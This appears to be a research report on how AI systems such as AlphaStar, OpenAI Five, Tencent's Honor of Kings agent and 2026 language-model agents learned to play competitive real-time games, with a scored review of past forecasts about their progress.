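DeepMind and Blizzard announced their StarCraft II project in November 2016 and released the research interface in August 2017. According to Korzekwa's timeline, on 3 November 2018 Vinyals showed videos of AlphaStar learning to beat the hardest built-in opponent. AlphaStar beat TLO 39 days later. A linear extrapolation from the project's first two years of results would probably have given a later date.

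Its training had two main stages, the first of which was imitation. The network learned from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% (Vinyals et al., 2019). At each moment, it received what the human player could see and predicted what that player would do next. Training then adjusted the network to make it more likely to predict the player's actual choice.

A network that simply imitates players can average their different plans into a poor one, so the researchers gave it a summary of each player's strategy, including the first 20 buildings and units the player made. This let the network learn to carry out many different plans, depending on the summary. They ended this stage by training it further on 16,000 wins by players rated above 6,200. In online games against people, the imitating agents had an average rating of 3,699, higher than 84% of ranked players.

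The second stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The agents also lost reward when their choices differed too much from human play, and in some games they gained extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game.

The human games mattered because a complicated plan usually fails the first few times. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground soldiers. If it then builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, it loses, and training makes it less likely to build aircraft again. Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect in short experiments on one map with one race:

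| Agent | Rating in the experiment |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human games | 149 |
| Built-in Very Easy opponent | 418 |
| Built-in Elite opponent | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

The StarCraft II agent trained without human games was weaker than the easiest built-in opponent listed. More training might have helped it, and OpenAI Five shows that imitating humans isn't necessary in every game. But OpenAI made its task easier by rewarding many intermediate events and scripting some decisions.

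### How the league worked

Ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies without producing a stronger player, as in the earlier example with three openings. DeepMind reported in *AlphaStar* (2019), a post published with the Nature paper, that even adding old versions as opponents was not enough to produce strong StarCraft agents. It therefore used a league containing three kinds of agent.

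1. Main agents try to beat everyone. They play 35% of their games against the current main agents and at least half against older versions from the whole league. The rest are mostly against old opponents that they can no longer beat.
2. Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents. An exploiter may find one unusual attack that beats them and be hopeless against everybody else. Once it succeeds or runs out of time, the league keeps a copy and the exploiter starts again from the imitating agent.
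3. League exploiters look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat.

The league also chooses opponents carefully, since an agent learns little from a player it always defeats. For main agents, the chance of meeting an old opponent B is proportional to

(1 − P(win against B))^p

where a higher p concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. Take p = 2 and an agent that beats three old opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The three weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.90. The agent therefore plays 1% of these games against the easiest opponent, 28% against the middle one and 71% against the one that usually beats it.

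The final league trained 12 agents at once for 44 days and saved almost 900 copies of them. In the short experiments, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The exploiters searched for flaws as human opponents would, but they could only find flaws that their own training led them to.

### From the first wins to Grandmaster

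The version that won in December 2018 was trained in an earlier, simpler league. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced those wins in January, describes 14 days of training on one race. The matches used a single map. DeepMind ranked MaNa among the ten strongest Protoss players, so the 5–0 win was against a very good professional, but not the world's best.

MaNa's live win in January suggested that internal ratings can overstate how well an agent plays against people. DeepMind had estimated that the camera-using version of AlphaStar was above 7,000 on DeepMind's internal leaderboard, well above TLO's 6,336, although the prototype that lost had trained for only seven days. When DeepMind later tested AlphaStar more rigorously against people online, under stricter limits, its ratings were much lower.

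Those online games gave the 2019 paper its main result. The final version could play all three races. It won 61 of its 90 games and reached Grandmaster level with each race. The rating formula from the first section of this report gives an idea of how it might have done against a player of TLO's strength:

| AlphaStar's race | Wins in 30 games | Rating | Expected win rate against a player rated 6,336 |
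|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 | 46% |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 | 31% |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 | 19% |

AlphaStar was close to professional level with one race and clearly below it with the other two. It also had the advantage of surprise because it played under anonymous accounts. DeepMind ended an earlier test after 50 games because players had worked out which account it was using. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this testing did not directly measure how well people could exploit the system in repeated games. MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses, and Churchill thought it was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen (Garisto, 2019).

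Visitors to BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention, could play AlphaStar on 1 and 2 November 2019, according to Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II*. A popular story among StarCraft fans is that Joona "Serral" Sotala, the 2018 world champion, played it there and lost, but there seems to be no reliable record of those games or their score. Even if the story is true, a few casual games at a convention are not a proper match, so a forecaster should not count them as a win over a world champion.

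### Tencent's Honor of Kings system

Honor of Kings is easier than Dota 2 in several ways. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) notes that the map is smaller, games are shorter and each hero has fewer abilities. Tencent also publishes the game, so its researchers could work with the game's developers.

Like OpenAI, they started with smaller problems. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a system for one-against-one games that collected about 500 years of play per hero each day. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents the full team version and concentrates on the problem of adding more heroes, which OpenAI had failed to solve.

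Adding heroes is difficult because the number of possible matches rises very quickly. With 17 heroes, there are about 4.9 million ways to choose two teams of five. With 40, there are about 214 billion. Early progress was a poor guide to how hard it would be to reach professional level with more heroes. Berner and colleagues were optimistic because using 80 heroes slowed learning by only about 20% in a test of early training, but OpenAI's attempt to reach professional level with 25 heroes failed. Tencent found that training on random teams from a pool of 40 had still not worked after 480 hours.

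Tencent first divided the 40 heroes into four groups of ten and trained a separate network on each group, with the same five heroes always facing the same other five. It then trained one larger network to imitate all four, and continued training that network with random teams drawn from all 40 heroes. This took 336 hours (two weeks).

A version with 20 heroes won all 30 of its games against professional teams. The 40-hero version played professionals every week from 13 February to 30 April 2020 and won 40 of 42 games. In the first five days of May, Tencent opened it to players at about the game's highest rank, who could play it as often as they liked and earned rewards for winning. It won 97.7% of 642,047 games.

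These are the best figures for any of the three systems. The 42 games against professionals are consistent with a win rate between 84% and 99%, and ten weeks of matches gave the professionals time to look for weaknesses. The public test was also harder than OpenAI's because weak players could not enter. But Honor of Kings had 101 heroes in October 2020, so the system had still not played the full game.

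### How long the projects took

The table measures time from the earliest start date that the public record supports. For Dota 2 and Honor of Kings, it covers only the team game.

| System | Start of the count | Months to first win over professionals | Months to best result | Months to best result under full rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | August 2017, one-against-one bot shown | At least 12 (one game against Team Secret) | At least 20 (2–0 over OG) | Never played under full rules |
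| AlphaStar | November 2016, project announced | 25 (5–0 over TLO) | 33 (Grandmaster in August 2019) | 33 (Grandmaster in August 2019) |
| Honor of Kings system | December 2018 at the latest | At least 14 (by February 2020) | At least 16 (40–2 against professionals) | None by late 2020 |

AlphaStar's dates are the most certain, although DeepMind may have begun work before its announcement. OpenAI must have started before August 2017, because it had a strong bot by then. The Tencent row is a rough lower limit, based on researchers already using Honor of Kings for experiments in 2018.

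The figures also depend on what counts as a first win. OpenAI first beat a professional in August 2017 if the one-against-one game counts, or in October 2018 if only a series win against a professional team does. An estimate of "about two years to professional level" therefore combines a single 17-minute game, a 5–0 series on one map and a ten-week test. Even so, all three projects probably took between one and three years to get their first win. The column for full rules contains only one result, which was below the level of the best humans.

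### Twenty-one years or two?

Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, gives a very different figure, estimating that AI took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level. He counts from 1998, when the first StarCraft came out, because StarCraft bot developers told him that a program could probably have beaten a new player from the beginning. He ends the count with AlphaStar's win over MaNa in December 2018.

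Both figures can be right because they measure different things. About 18½ of the 21 years had passed when DeepMind and Blizzard announced their project. Until then, hobbyists and university researchers wrote most StarCraft programs, combining hand-written rules with other techniques. Vinyals and colleagues say that none of these programs had beaten even strong casual players. So for most of the 21 years, nobody had both the methods and the money that DeepMind had in the last 2½ or so.

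The long figure also has problems. It starts with the 1998 StarCraft but ends with AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II instead. Korzekwa acknowledges that the starting point rests on private conversations. He labels the end point "superhuman" in his table, but in his text he says only that AlphaStar was at a broadly high professional level. If the end point were a fair series win over the world champion, the period would extend past 2018.

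The short figure is misleading in a different way. Laboratories choose when to start, so two years is how long the work took once the methods and hardware were nearly ready. DeepMind announced its StarCraft project eight months after its Go program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. By then it had good reason to think that reinforcement learning could handle a harder game. An equally enthusiastic team that started in 2005 would have needed more than two years.

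A forecast should estimate separately how long it will take for a serious project to start and how long the project will then take. As an invented example, suppose there is a 30% chance each year that a well-funded laboratory starts a serious attempt, and that an attempt takes two years and has a 60% chance of success. To succeed within four years, the project has to start in the first two, which has a 1 − 0.7² = 51% chance. The chance of success within four years is therefore about 31%. If a laboratory started today, it would be 60%, so the forecast depends heavily on whether anyone is making a serious attempt.

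### The projects that are missing from the table

The three projects in the table are there because they succeeded. Laboratories write long papers about beating champions but seldom write about projects they abandon.

At least two other company projects from the same period belong in the comparison. Facebook built CherryPi for Brood War, and Tencent's TStarBots beat the strongest built-in opponents in StarCraft II. Neither had beaten professionals by the time of the 2019 AlphaStar paper, which states that no earlier StarCraft program had done so. Counting them lowers the success rate from three out of three to three out of five, or 60%. If three more projects failed without being reported, the rate would be three out of eight, or 38%.

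This is a very small sample, and the two added projects may have had less money or more modest aims, but a success rate of 100% is surely too high. The bias also makes projects look faster than is typical, because one that would have needed six years is more likely to lose its funding before it finishes.

The three successful teams also had help from the companies that made the games. Blizzard supplied DeepMind with human games and access to its servers, Valve worked with OpenAI on a faster way to read information from Dota 2, and Tencent used its own game. A laboratory without this help might take longer.

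### Why Go programs became more dominant

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017. DeepMind then built a stronger program that learned without human games. Neither OpenAI Five nor AlphaStar showed that it was clearly better than the best humans in the full game.

One reason is that a Go program can search through possible moves and replies before it plays, because the whole board is visible and the result of each move is certain. AlphaStar could not do this reliably because some of what its opponent was building was hidden. Its network chose each action directly, as OpenAI Five's did, so its response to an unfamiliar strategy depended entirely on its training.

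Go also stays the same from year to year, so a program from 2017 can still play today's game. Dota 2 went from version 7.13 to version 7.21d between OpenAI Five's first listed match and its last, and OpenAI switched to the final version only eight days before playing OG. The game now has heroes and items that a program from 2019 was never trained on. StarCraft's maps change too. Blizzard replaced some of them shortly before AlphaStar's online test, and DeepMind used only the four familiar maps out of seven.

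The evidence that the speed limit was another reason is weak. In Vinyals and colleagues' short experiments, agents that trained with no limit on their actions reached a rating of 1,392, compared with 1,540 for agents under the normal limit. The researchers suggest that the faster agents spent more of their training on controlling soldiers in battle and less on learning different strategies. The result might have been different with longer training.

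Perhaps the simplest reason is that the developers stopped early. OpenAI retired its system from competition two days after the OG match, and its list of matches against professionals does not include the stronger system it trained afterwards. Berner and colleagues ended that second training run while the system was still improving, because the run had already done what they needed. The 2019 results are therefore a lower limit on what these methods could have achieved.

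## How past forecasts about these games turned out

Researchers and amateur forecasters made predictions about these results before and during the projects. The few that can be scored suggest that people expected AI's first win over a professional slightly too late and its first win over the very best players much too early.

The Brier score is a common measure for forecasts that give a probability. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

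### What AI researchers expected in 2016

In May and June 2016, 352 machine-learning researchers answered a survey about when AI would reach various milestones. Each saw only a few of the milestones, and 24 gave dates for the one on StarCraft II. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that their combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of reaching that milestone within six years, or by about mid-2022.

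The paper's table cuts off the StarCraft item after "at least 50", probably because the typesetting software treated the percent sign as the start of a comment. The full wording, in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), is to beat the best human players "at least 50% of the time, given a video of the screen". Respondents estimated when this would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

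AlphaStar did not meet this standard, because it beat professionals but not the best ones, and it received a list of objects rather than video. But the survey question included no speed limits, and DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's speed. A laboratory that removed the limits and added a network to recognise objects on the screen might have succeeded by 2020. No laboratory is known to have tried, so people can still disagree about whether it was feasible.

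Levermore (2023) scored all 32 of the survey's narrow milestones and first counted StarCraft as achieved, but changed the verdict after a reader pointed out that AlphaStar had not beaten the champions. The change did not affect the StarCraft item's Brier score, because Levermore had treated the forecast as 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone is achieved. The forecast came from respondents who had been asked for dates rather than probabilities. Their medians were a 10% chance within two years, 50% within five and 90% within ten, and Levermore used 50% because the five-year mark had passed by the time of the scoring but the ten-year mark had not.

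The 90% forecast will be a harder test. Levermore's method allows a laboratory an extra year to build the system, so this forecast will be scored in mid-2027. If nobody has built one by then, the score will be 0.81.

Levermore judged that, across all the milestones, the researchers had expected about nine to be met by early 2023 and that ten had been. Their Brier score was 0.21, a little better than they would have scored by giving every milestone a 50% chance. But AI had progressed more slowly than they expected in games and robotics, and faster in writing text and code.

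### Whether later surveys kept the question

The next survey took place in late 2019, just as DeepMind was finishing its work on AlphaStar. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reused 18 of the original milestones and added four, but left out StarCraft. They note that AlphaStar had not beaten the very best players. They also mistakenly describe it as using video input.

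The 2019 survey replaced the 2016 survey's "feasible" with "achieved and made public". The new wording makes a forecast much easier to settle, but it also changes what people are predicting, because a laboratory must also choose to do the work. Answers from the two years are not directly comparable. A later date in 2019 could mean that researchers thought the task was harder, or only that they doubted that anyone would attempt it.

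The StarCraft question was repeated in 2022 and 2023 with its original wording. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues kept every milestone from 2016, including any they thought AI had already reached. In 2023, researchers thought the StarCraft milestone had at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. Their forecast was about half a year later than the one from 2022, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers still put the milestone in the future, although the 2016 survey's median date for it had already passed.

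The result also depends on how the answers are combined. For the milestone of beating professional testers at all Atari games, Grace and Salvatier's team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a median of 8.8 years, or early 2025. Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of the numbers that define the curves, which gave late 2033 for the 2016 answers. So the six-year figure for StarCraft, which is based on only 24 people's answers, is not very precise.

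Even the Atari outcome is disputed. Zhang and colleagues count the milestone as reached in March 2020, when DeepMind published its Agent57 system, but Levermore judged three years later that nobody had reached it.

### Two Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast future events, and it combines their answers into a community forecast. For its question *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat*, 258 people forecast when AI would beat a StarCraft II professional. The community median was 8 August 2019, and the middle half of the probability lay between 29 January 2019 and 29 July 2020. The question resolved on 24 January 2019, when DeepMind announced AlphaStar's wins over TLO and MaNa.

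The result came about six and a half months before the median and five days before the middle range began. A good forecaster should see a result this early about one time in four, so this isn't a terrible miss. Metaculus gave the community a baseline score of 22.5, where zero is the score for spreading probability evenly over the allowed dates.

The size of the error depends on when people made the forecast. In July 2017, someone who chose August 2019 expected a wait of 25 months, and the actual wait was 19. In December 2018, someone who chose the same date expected a wait of eight months, and the actual wait was less than two. Metaculus normally shows the last community forecast before a question closes, so the August median probably dates from January 2019. If so, the community put nearly a quarter of its probability on the next few days, which suggests that some forecasters had guessed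 what DeepMind was about to announce.

AlphaStar had already won its matches in private, so for several weeks people were forecasting a past event without any public evidence that it had happened. Similarly, the researchers surveyed in late 2019 gave the Atari milestone a 50% chance by 2024, and DeepMind published Agent57 about half a year after the survey.

The wins were impressive partly because the humans had never faced such an opponent. In a message reproduced by Fortune (2019), TLO defended MaNa against people who thought he had played badly, writing that it was very difficult to play something so unlike a human without having done so before.

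A second Metaculus question, *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* (SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050, 2019), was harder to satisfy. It opened on 17 November 2019. The players AlphaStar had already beaten didn't qualify, since even MaNa seems to have finished 13th in the 2018 professional circuit (AI Impacts, 2020). The rumoured win over Serral at BlizzCon, even if it was real, came two weeks before the question opened.

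The question closed on 30 November 2023, and Metaculus resolved it as later than that date. The community forecast, from 154 people, was also for a later date. That forecast deserves little credit if it was made near the deadline, when it was clear that no match was coming. A fair test would use the forecasts from late 2019, when AlphaStar had just reached Grandmaster and a win over a top-ten player seemed close.

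Nobody won such a match, probably mainly because DeepMind had stopped trying. Garisto reported that DeepMind considered its benchmark met and the StarCraft II challenge complete, even though AlphaStar could not beat the best player in the world. The following four years without a win are therefore weak evidence about how hard it is to beat a top-ten player.

### Alex Irpan's predictions about AlphaStar

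AlphaStar's first wins made some well-informed people too confident. In February 2019, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan predicted that within a year AlphaStar would beat any professional in a best-of-five series, on any map and with any matchup of races. He assumed that DeepMind would take away AlphaStar's view of the whole map but add no other restrictions. If DeepMind also limited its actions per minute, he still thought the chance was over 50%.

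DeepMind added a speed limit, so only the second forecast applies. Irpan (2019) lowered its probability from about 55% to 45% in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, written after the Nature paper came out and with a few months left before the deadline. AlphaStar had not shown this ability by February 2020, so the original forecast gets a Brier score of 0.30 and the revised one 0.20. Both are close to the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get, so the outcome is weak evidence about Irpan's judgement.

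Irpan's forecast from July 2019 failed more clearly. DeepMind had just announced that AlphaStar would play anonymously on the European server, and Irpan wrote, "I expect it to beat everyone in blind games by this point". AlphaStar's final version lost 29 of its 90 games there, and Irpan called the prediction "rather decidedly wrong". The forecast has no Brier score because Irpan didn't give a probability.

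Irpan assumed that the online trial was a formality, because DeepMind had usually announced results only when it was very confident in them. In hindsight, he thought that DeepMind had disclosed the trial partly for legal reasons, and that it had been confident enough to test AlphaStar but not necessarily sure that it would win. An announced test is weaker evidence of a system's ability than a published result, because the laboratory may not yet know how the test will go. Musk's challenge to the League of Legends champions is weaker still, because he made it before Grok 5 had come out.

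Irpan also thought that chess and Go had given people the wrong expectations. A program can only become superhuman at those games by finding better moves than humans do. A StarCraft player also has to carry out each move, and AlphaStar could win with worse decisions because it executed them so well. If he was right, AlphaStar's wins over professionals in 2018 did not mean that its decisions were better than theirs, and there was less reason to expect it to pull far ahead once DeepMind restricted its speed.

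### A pessimistic forecast about Dota 2

A more pessimistic forecast appeared on the forum LessWrong, in a comment on Korzekwa's September 2019 article about AlphaStar. The commenter argued that Dota 2 had too many possible hero combinations for reinforcement learning to handle, and proposed a test using single draft, a mode in which each player chooses from a few heroes offered at random. The commenter was about 75% confident that, without a "paradigm shift" at least as significant as the deep learning revolution, reinforcement-learning agents would never beat top professionals under these rules, even with up to 100 times the computing power of the projects at the time.

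OpenAI's failure with 25 heroes supported this view. But Tencent's 40-hero system for Honor of Kings was beating professionals within months of the comment, and it used reinforcement learning without any obvious paradigm shift.

The number of combinations turned out to be a poor measure of difficulty. Going from 17 heroes to 40 multiplies the number of possible matches by about 44,000, and Tencent's method coped with that. Going from 40 to the 117 heroes that Dota 2 had in 2019 multiplies it by another 105,000:

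C(117,5) × C(112,5) ≈ 2.2 × 10^16 possible matches

Here C(n,5) is the number of ways to choose five heroes from n. A network doesn't have to learn each combination separately, because much of what it learns about a hero carries over to other teams. Dota 2 is also more complicated than Honor of Kings, so Tencent's success doesn't refute the forecast.

Almost nothing could settle this forecast soon, because "never" has no deadline, "paradigm shift" has no agreed meaning, and no laboratory is known to have tried Dota 2 with every hero. One version that could be scored is that no AI system will win a best-of-five single-draft series against a top-eight team by the end of 2025.

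### Pokémon and Slay the Spire 2

The most recent scored forecasts are about general language models, so they are closer to this report's question. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, made ten predictions about what AI could do by the end of the year. Cotra scored them as of 13 August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). Two were about playing games.

In a January post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra was about 80% confident that AI would match a typical ten-year-old at Pokémon or another video game of similar difficulty. The AI could not be specially trained for the game, and its harness had to be general and give no more help than an existing Pokémon harness. In May, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought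 was not far from a ten-year-old's time. Cotra counted the prediction as fulfilled.

Although this came months before the deadline, it wasn't necessarily earlier than Cotra expected. Suppose that the chance of success was the same in every month. An 80% chance over the 11½ months from mid-January leaves a 20% chance of failure, and the time by which success was as likely as not is

11½ × ln(0.5) / ln(0.2) ≈ 5 months

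That gives mid-June, which is about when Fable finished the game.

The harder prediction was about Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which the player improves a deck while fighting a series of enemies. Cotra gave about a 20% chance that AI would match a top player's win rate with a general harness, no training on the game and no guides to it in the model's training data. The August wording, unlike the January one, specifies a top player with 50 hours of practice.

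Agents had not reached this level by August. In the best example Cotra found, they won 6 of 10 games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 games two levels higher. They also used a harness designed for Slay the Spire, which the prediction did not allow. The deadline was four and a half months away, so the forecast could still be wrong.

Pokémon and Slay the Spire 2 both wait for the player to choose, so a model isn't penalized for taking ten seconds over each decision. Finishing Pokémon is therefore very weak evidence of whether a model could play StarCraft. The Slay the Spire 2 result may be more useful. Even with unlimited time to think, the agents were well short of a top human at a new game, which suggests that faster replies wouldn't be enough.

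### Early wins and missing champions

The table puts the forecasts side by side.

| Forecast | Event | Expectation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of researchers, May–June 2016 | Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time from video | 50% by about mid-2022 | Not achieved by February 2023, in Levermore's judgement |
| Metaculus, probably January 2019 | Impressive defeat of a StarCraft II professional | Median of 8 August 2019 | December 2018, announced 24 January 2019 |
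| Irpan, February 2019 | AlphaStar able to beat any professional under a speed limit | About 55% by February 2020 | Not shown |
| Irpan, July 2019 | AlphaStar beats everyone in anonymous games | Expected, no probability | Lost 29 of 90 games |
| LessWrong reader, about September 2019 | Reinforcement learning never masters Dota 2 with varied heroes | 75% | Unsettled |
| Metaculus question, opened November 2019 | Defeat of a top-ten StarCraft II player | Later than 30 November 2023, probably recorded near the deadline | Had not happened by 30 November 2023 |
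| Planned Obsolescence, January 2026 | Pokémon at a ten-year-old's level | 80% by the end of 2026 | Reached by June 2026 |
| Planned Obsolescence, January 2026 | Slay the Spire 2 at a top player's level | 20% by the end of 2026 | Not reached by August 2026 |

First wins in competitive games came somewhat earlier than forecasters expected. This happened with poker as well as StarCraft. By Zhang and colleagues' calculation, the 2016 researchers gave the poker milestone a 50% chance of being reached by mid-2021, and a program called Pluribus beat top players in July 2019. These early wins don't show that experts underestimate AI in general, because the same researchers expected about four of the milestones that Zhang and colleagues tracked to be reached by the start of 2022, and only two were. The early wins might justify forecasting a first win some months sooner, but not years sooner.

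Forecasts that AI would beat the very best players, or beat everyone, did much worse. None of the three StarCraft forecasts came true by its expected date. One reason is that the standard is far higher, since an AI can win a first series by surprising its opponents but can't stay dominant that way. People also seem to have treated the first win as proof that dominance would follow within a year.

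The other reason is that DeepMind and OpenAI both stopped working on these games soon after their headline results. A first win brings most of the publicity, so the next improvement is worth less to a company even if it is technically easy. Anyone forecasting dominance therefore needs a reason to expect that somebody will keep funding the work.

Progress on Angry Birds, a much simpler game about knocking down towers with a catapult, was slower than researchers first forecast, possibly because no large laboratory took an interest. In 2016, researchers gave AI an even chance of beating the best human players within three years. In 2019, they moved the date to late 2022. Zhang and colleagues reported in June 2022 that it still hadn't happened, and that university teams with little computing power had won most of the annual competitions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a large laboratory might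 already be able to do it, while the competition's organisers suspect that deep learning is poorly suited to the game. Nobody can tell who is right until a well-funded team tries.

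## How well language-model agents play real-time games now

In 2026, researchers published several tests of language models in games that, unlike Pokémon, don't normally wait for the player. In some tests the game keeps running while the model works out its reply, and in others it pauses. Pausing can change an agent's score more than switching from one leading model to another, so scores are hard to interpret without knowing whether the game paused.

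### Brood War between language models

Swerdlow ran 171 matches of Brood War between AI agents in September 2026, and the game kept running while they thought. Each system was a model at a particular effort setting, which controls how much it reasons before acting, inside a coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. Every system in the published top ten played 18 games, which is consistent with a single round robin of 19 systems.

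| System | Wins–losses | APM | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, extra-high effort | 18–0 | 12.6 | $10.54 |
| Astra, medium | 16–2 | 17.2 | $15.11 |
| Claude Fable | 15–3 | 12.6 | $12.24 |
| Astra, low | 14–4 | 25.7 | $21.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 13–5 | 10.1 | $5.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 12–6 | 18.1 | $9.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12–6 | 10.5 | $20.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high | 11–7 | 8.0 | $3.23 |
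| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 9–9 | 23.8 | $0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, extra-high | 9–9 | 15.8 | $2.10 |

Astra at its highest setting won all 18 of its games and was almost certainly among the best players in the group. A system that wins 85% of its games would win 18 in a row only about 5% of the time. Most of the other differences in wins are too small to mean much. Even Astra's highest and lowest settings, which won 18 and 14 games, would differ by that much about one time in ten if they were equally good.

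Every opponent was another language model, so these records don't show how Astra compares with human players. Swerdlow judged from watching the games that no agent rose above beginner level. Swerdlow thinks a beginner who knew one trick, an early attack with defensive cannons built near the enemy's base, would have won every match.

The agents were bad at turning an economy into an army. They were slow to research better soldiers, and they sent basic ones into defended bases one or two at a time. Codex often split the work among several copies of its model, with one running the economy, another producing soldiers and another commanding them. Because the copies exchanged little information, the commander sent each new soldier straight into an attack while the others were planning a larger army.

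Codex's most effective tactic was harassment, sending a worker across the map to attack the enemy's workers or buildings. The opposing agent often stopped everything else for dozens of seconds while it decided how to respond. A competent human would probably deal with a single worker in a moment, so the tactic worked mainly because the opponents were slow.

Claude Fable more often tried to play a full game, building a larger economy and advanced units. It won one match after building flying soldiers. In another, it had put up the buildings for a stronger army when Opus 5 overran it.

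In one 43-minute game, Grok 4.6 issued only six batches of commands, about one every seven minutes, and never built a soldier. Slow thinking probably doesn't explain this, because Grok's log for the game contains 11,138 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one), which would take about three minutes to write at a realistic 64 tokens a second. For most of the other 40 minutes, Grok wasn't checking the game and acting.

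### What a game costs

The most successful system was not the most expensive. Astra cost half as much per game at its highest effort setting as at its lowest, because its cost depended on how often it acted rather than how much it reasoned. The cost per game divided by actions per minute (APM) was between 82 and 88 cents at all three Astra settings. This is probably because the model rereads the game state and its own history with each request, and the low-effort version made more requests.

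If that pattern held at higher speeds, Astra would cost about $250 a game to run at a professional's 300 APM. Putting more commands into each reply would lower the cost.

Staging a match is affordable at current prices. At Astra's $10.54 a game, a seven-game series would cost about $74, and 50 practice games would cost $527. But having the agent learn from a million games would cost about $10.5 million, and it would still play each one at 12.6 actions per minute.

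### League of Legends against beginner bots

Yu's LOLPlay test, from November 2026, has 36 tasks, all smaller than winning a match. In each, the agent controls one champion and has 5 to 20 minutes to do something specific, such as buy a certain item or destroy a tower, while the game runs without pausing. Twenty-six of the tasks have no enemy champions, and in the other ten the enemies are the game's own bots at beginner difficulty.

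Three models tried each of the 36 tasks once at each of three effort settings, and completed the task in 40 of 324 runs (12%). GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 25% of tasks (nine of 36) at both low and medium effort. Two people who had each played more than 200 matches of League of Legends completed all 36 tasks between them under the same time limits, which shows that the tasks are feasible but not how often a typical player would succeed.

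Yu also checked each requirement within a task separately. The table combines all three models at all three settings.

| Requirement | Times met |
|---|---|
| Learn an ability to a minimum level | 25 of 36 |
| Reach a minimum character level | 52 of 108 |
| Own a particular item | 4 of 9 |
| Kill a minimum number of creeps or monsters | 10 of 144 |
| Kill an enemy champion | 0 of 45 |
| Help an ally kill an enemy champion | 0 of 27 |

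The agents did best at things that need little timing. A champion gains experience by standing near creeps as they die, and choosing an ability takes one key press. To earn gold from a creep, the player has to land the final blow within a short window. One task required only ten such kills in seven minutes, and every model failed it at every setting.

Of the 40 successes, 38 were in tasks about the economy or developing a champion. The other two were in a combat task that required the agent only to reach level 5 without dying more than once. No agent killed a beginner bot when a task required it. The 25% success rate is therefore a poor measure of how close agents are to playing League of Legends.

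In one run, Astra was playing the champion Warwick and fighting a group of monsters when it took a screenshot, and its reply took 145 seconds. Warwick killed one of the monsters about four seconds after the screenshot and died 12 seconds after that. By the time the reply arrived, the game was showing a warning that the player seemed to be absent. The agent clicked on a spot that had been part of the battle but was now inside the warning box.

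### Eight decisions a minute

In Yu's test, Astra's average response time of 7.47 seconds at low effort allows

60 / 7.47 ≈ 8 decisions a minute

or about 360 in a 45-minute game. OpenAI Five made about 20,000 in a Dota 2 game of that length.

The delay before the agent reacts to something is longer than 7.47 seconds. The agent finishes one reply before it takes its next screenshot, so an event at a random moment waits half a cycle on average before the agent sees it, and then a full cycle for the response:

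1.5 × 7.47 ≈ 11 seconds

A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to something simple.

Suppose a fight lasts ten seconds. An agent that takes 7.47 seconds to reply can respond to the fight before it ends only if it takes its next screenshot within the first 2.53 seconds, which happens 34% of the time (2.53 / 7.47). Otherwise, its first order based on seeing the fight comes after the fight is over. To be sure of giving ten such orders during the fight, it would have to reply in about 0.9 seconds.

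Swerdlow's winner played at 12.6 actions per minute (APM), or about one command every five seconds. A professional plays at 300 APM, about 24 times as fast. An agent that replies eight times a minute would need to issue about 37 commands per reply to reach 300 APM, all based on a view of the game that was already out of date.

More thinking lengthens the delay. At high effort, Astra's average response time rose to 16.67 seconds, which limited it to 3.6 decisions a minute and gave it an average reaction time of 25 seconds. Its success rate fell from 25% to 16.7%, and it ran out of time in 23 of the 36 tasks.

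This fall is weak evidence that delay was the problem, because it was from nine tasks to six and the agent tried each task only once per setting. The difference is 8.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9.5 if the runs are treated as independent. Yu doesn't claim that delay caused the fall. In Brood War, by contrast, Astra won most often at its highest setting. Workers there keep mining and soldiers keep following orders while the model thinks, so a long pause may do less harm than in a League of Legends fight.

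### What a pause does to a score

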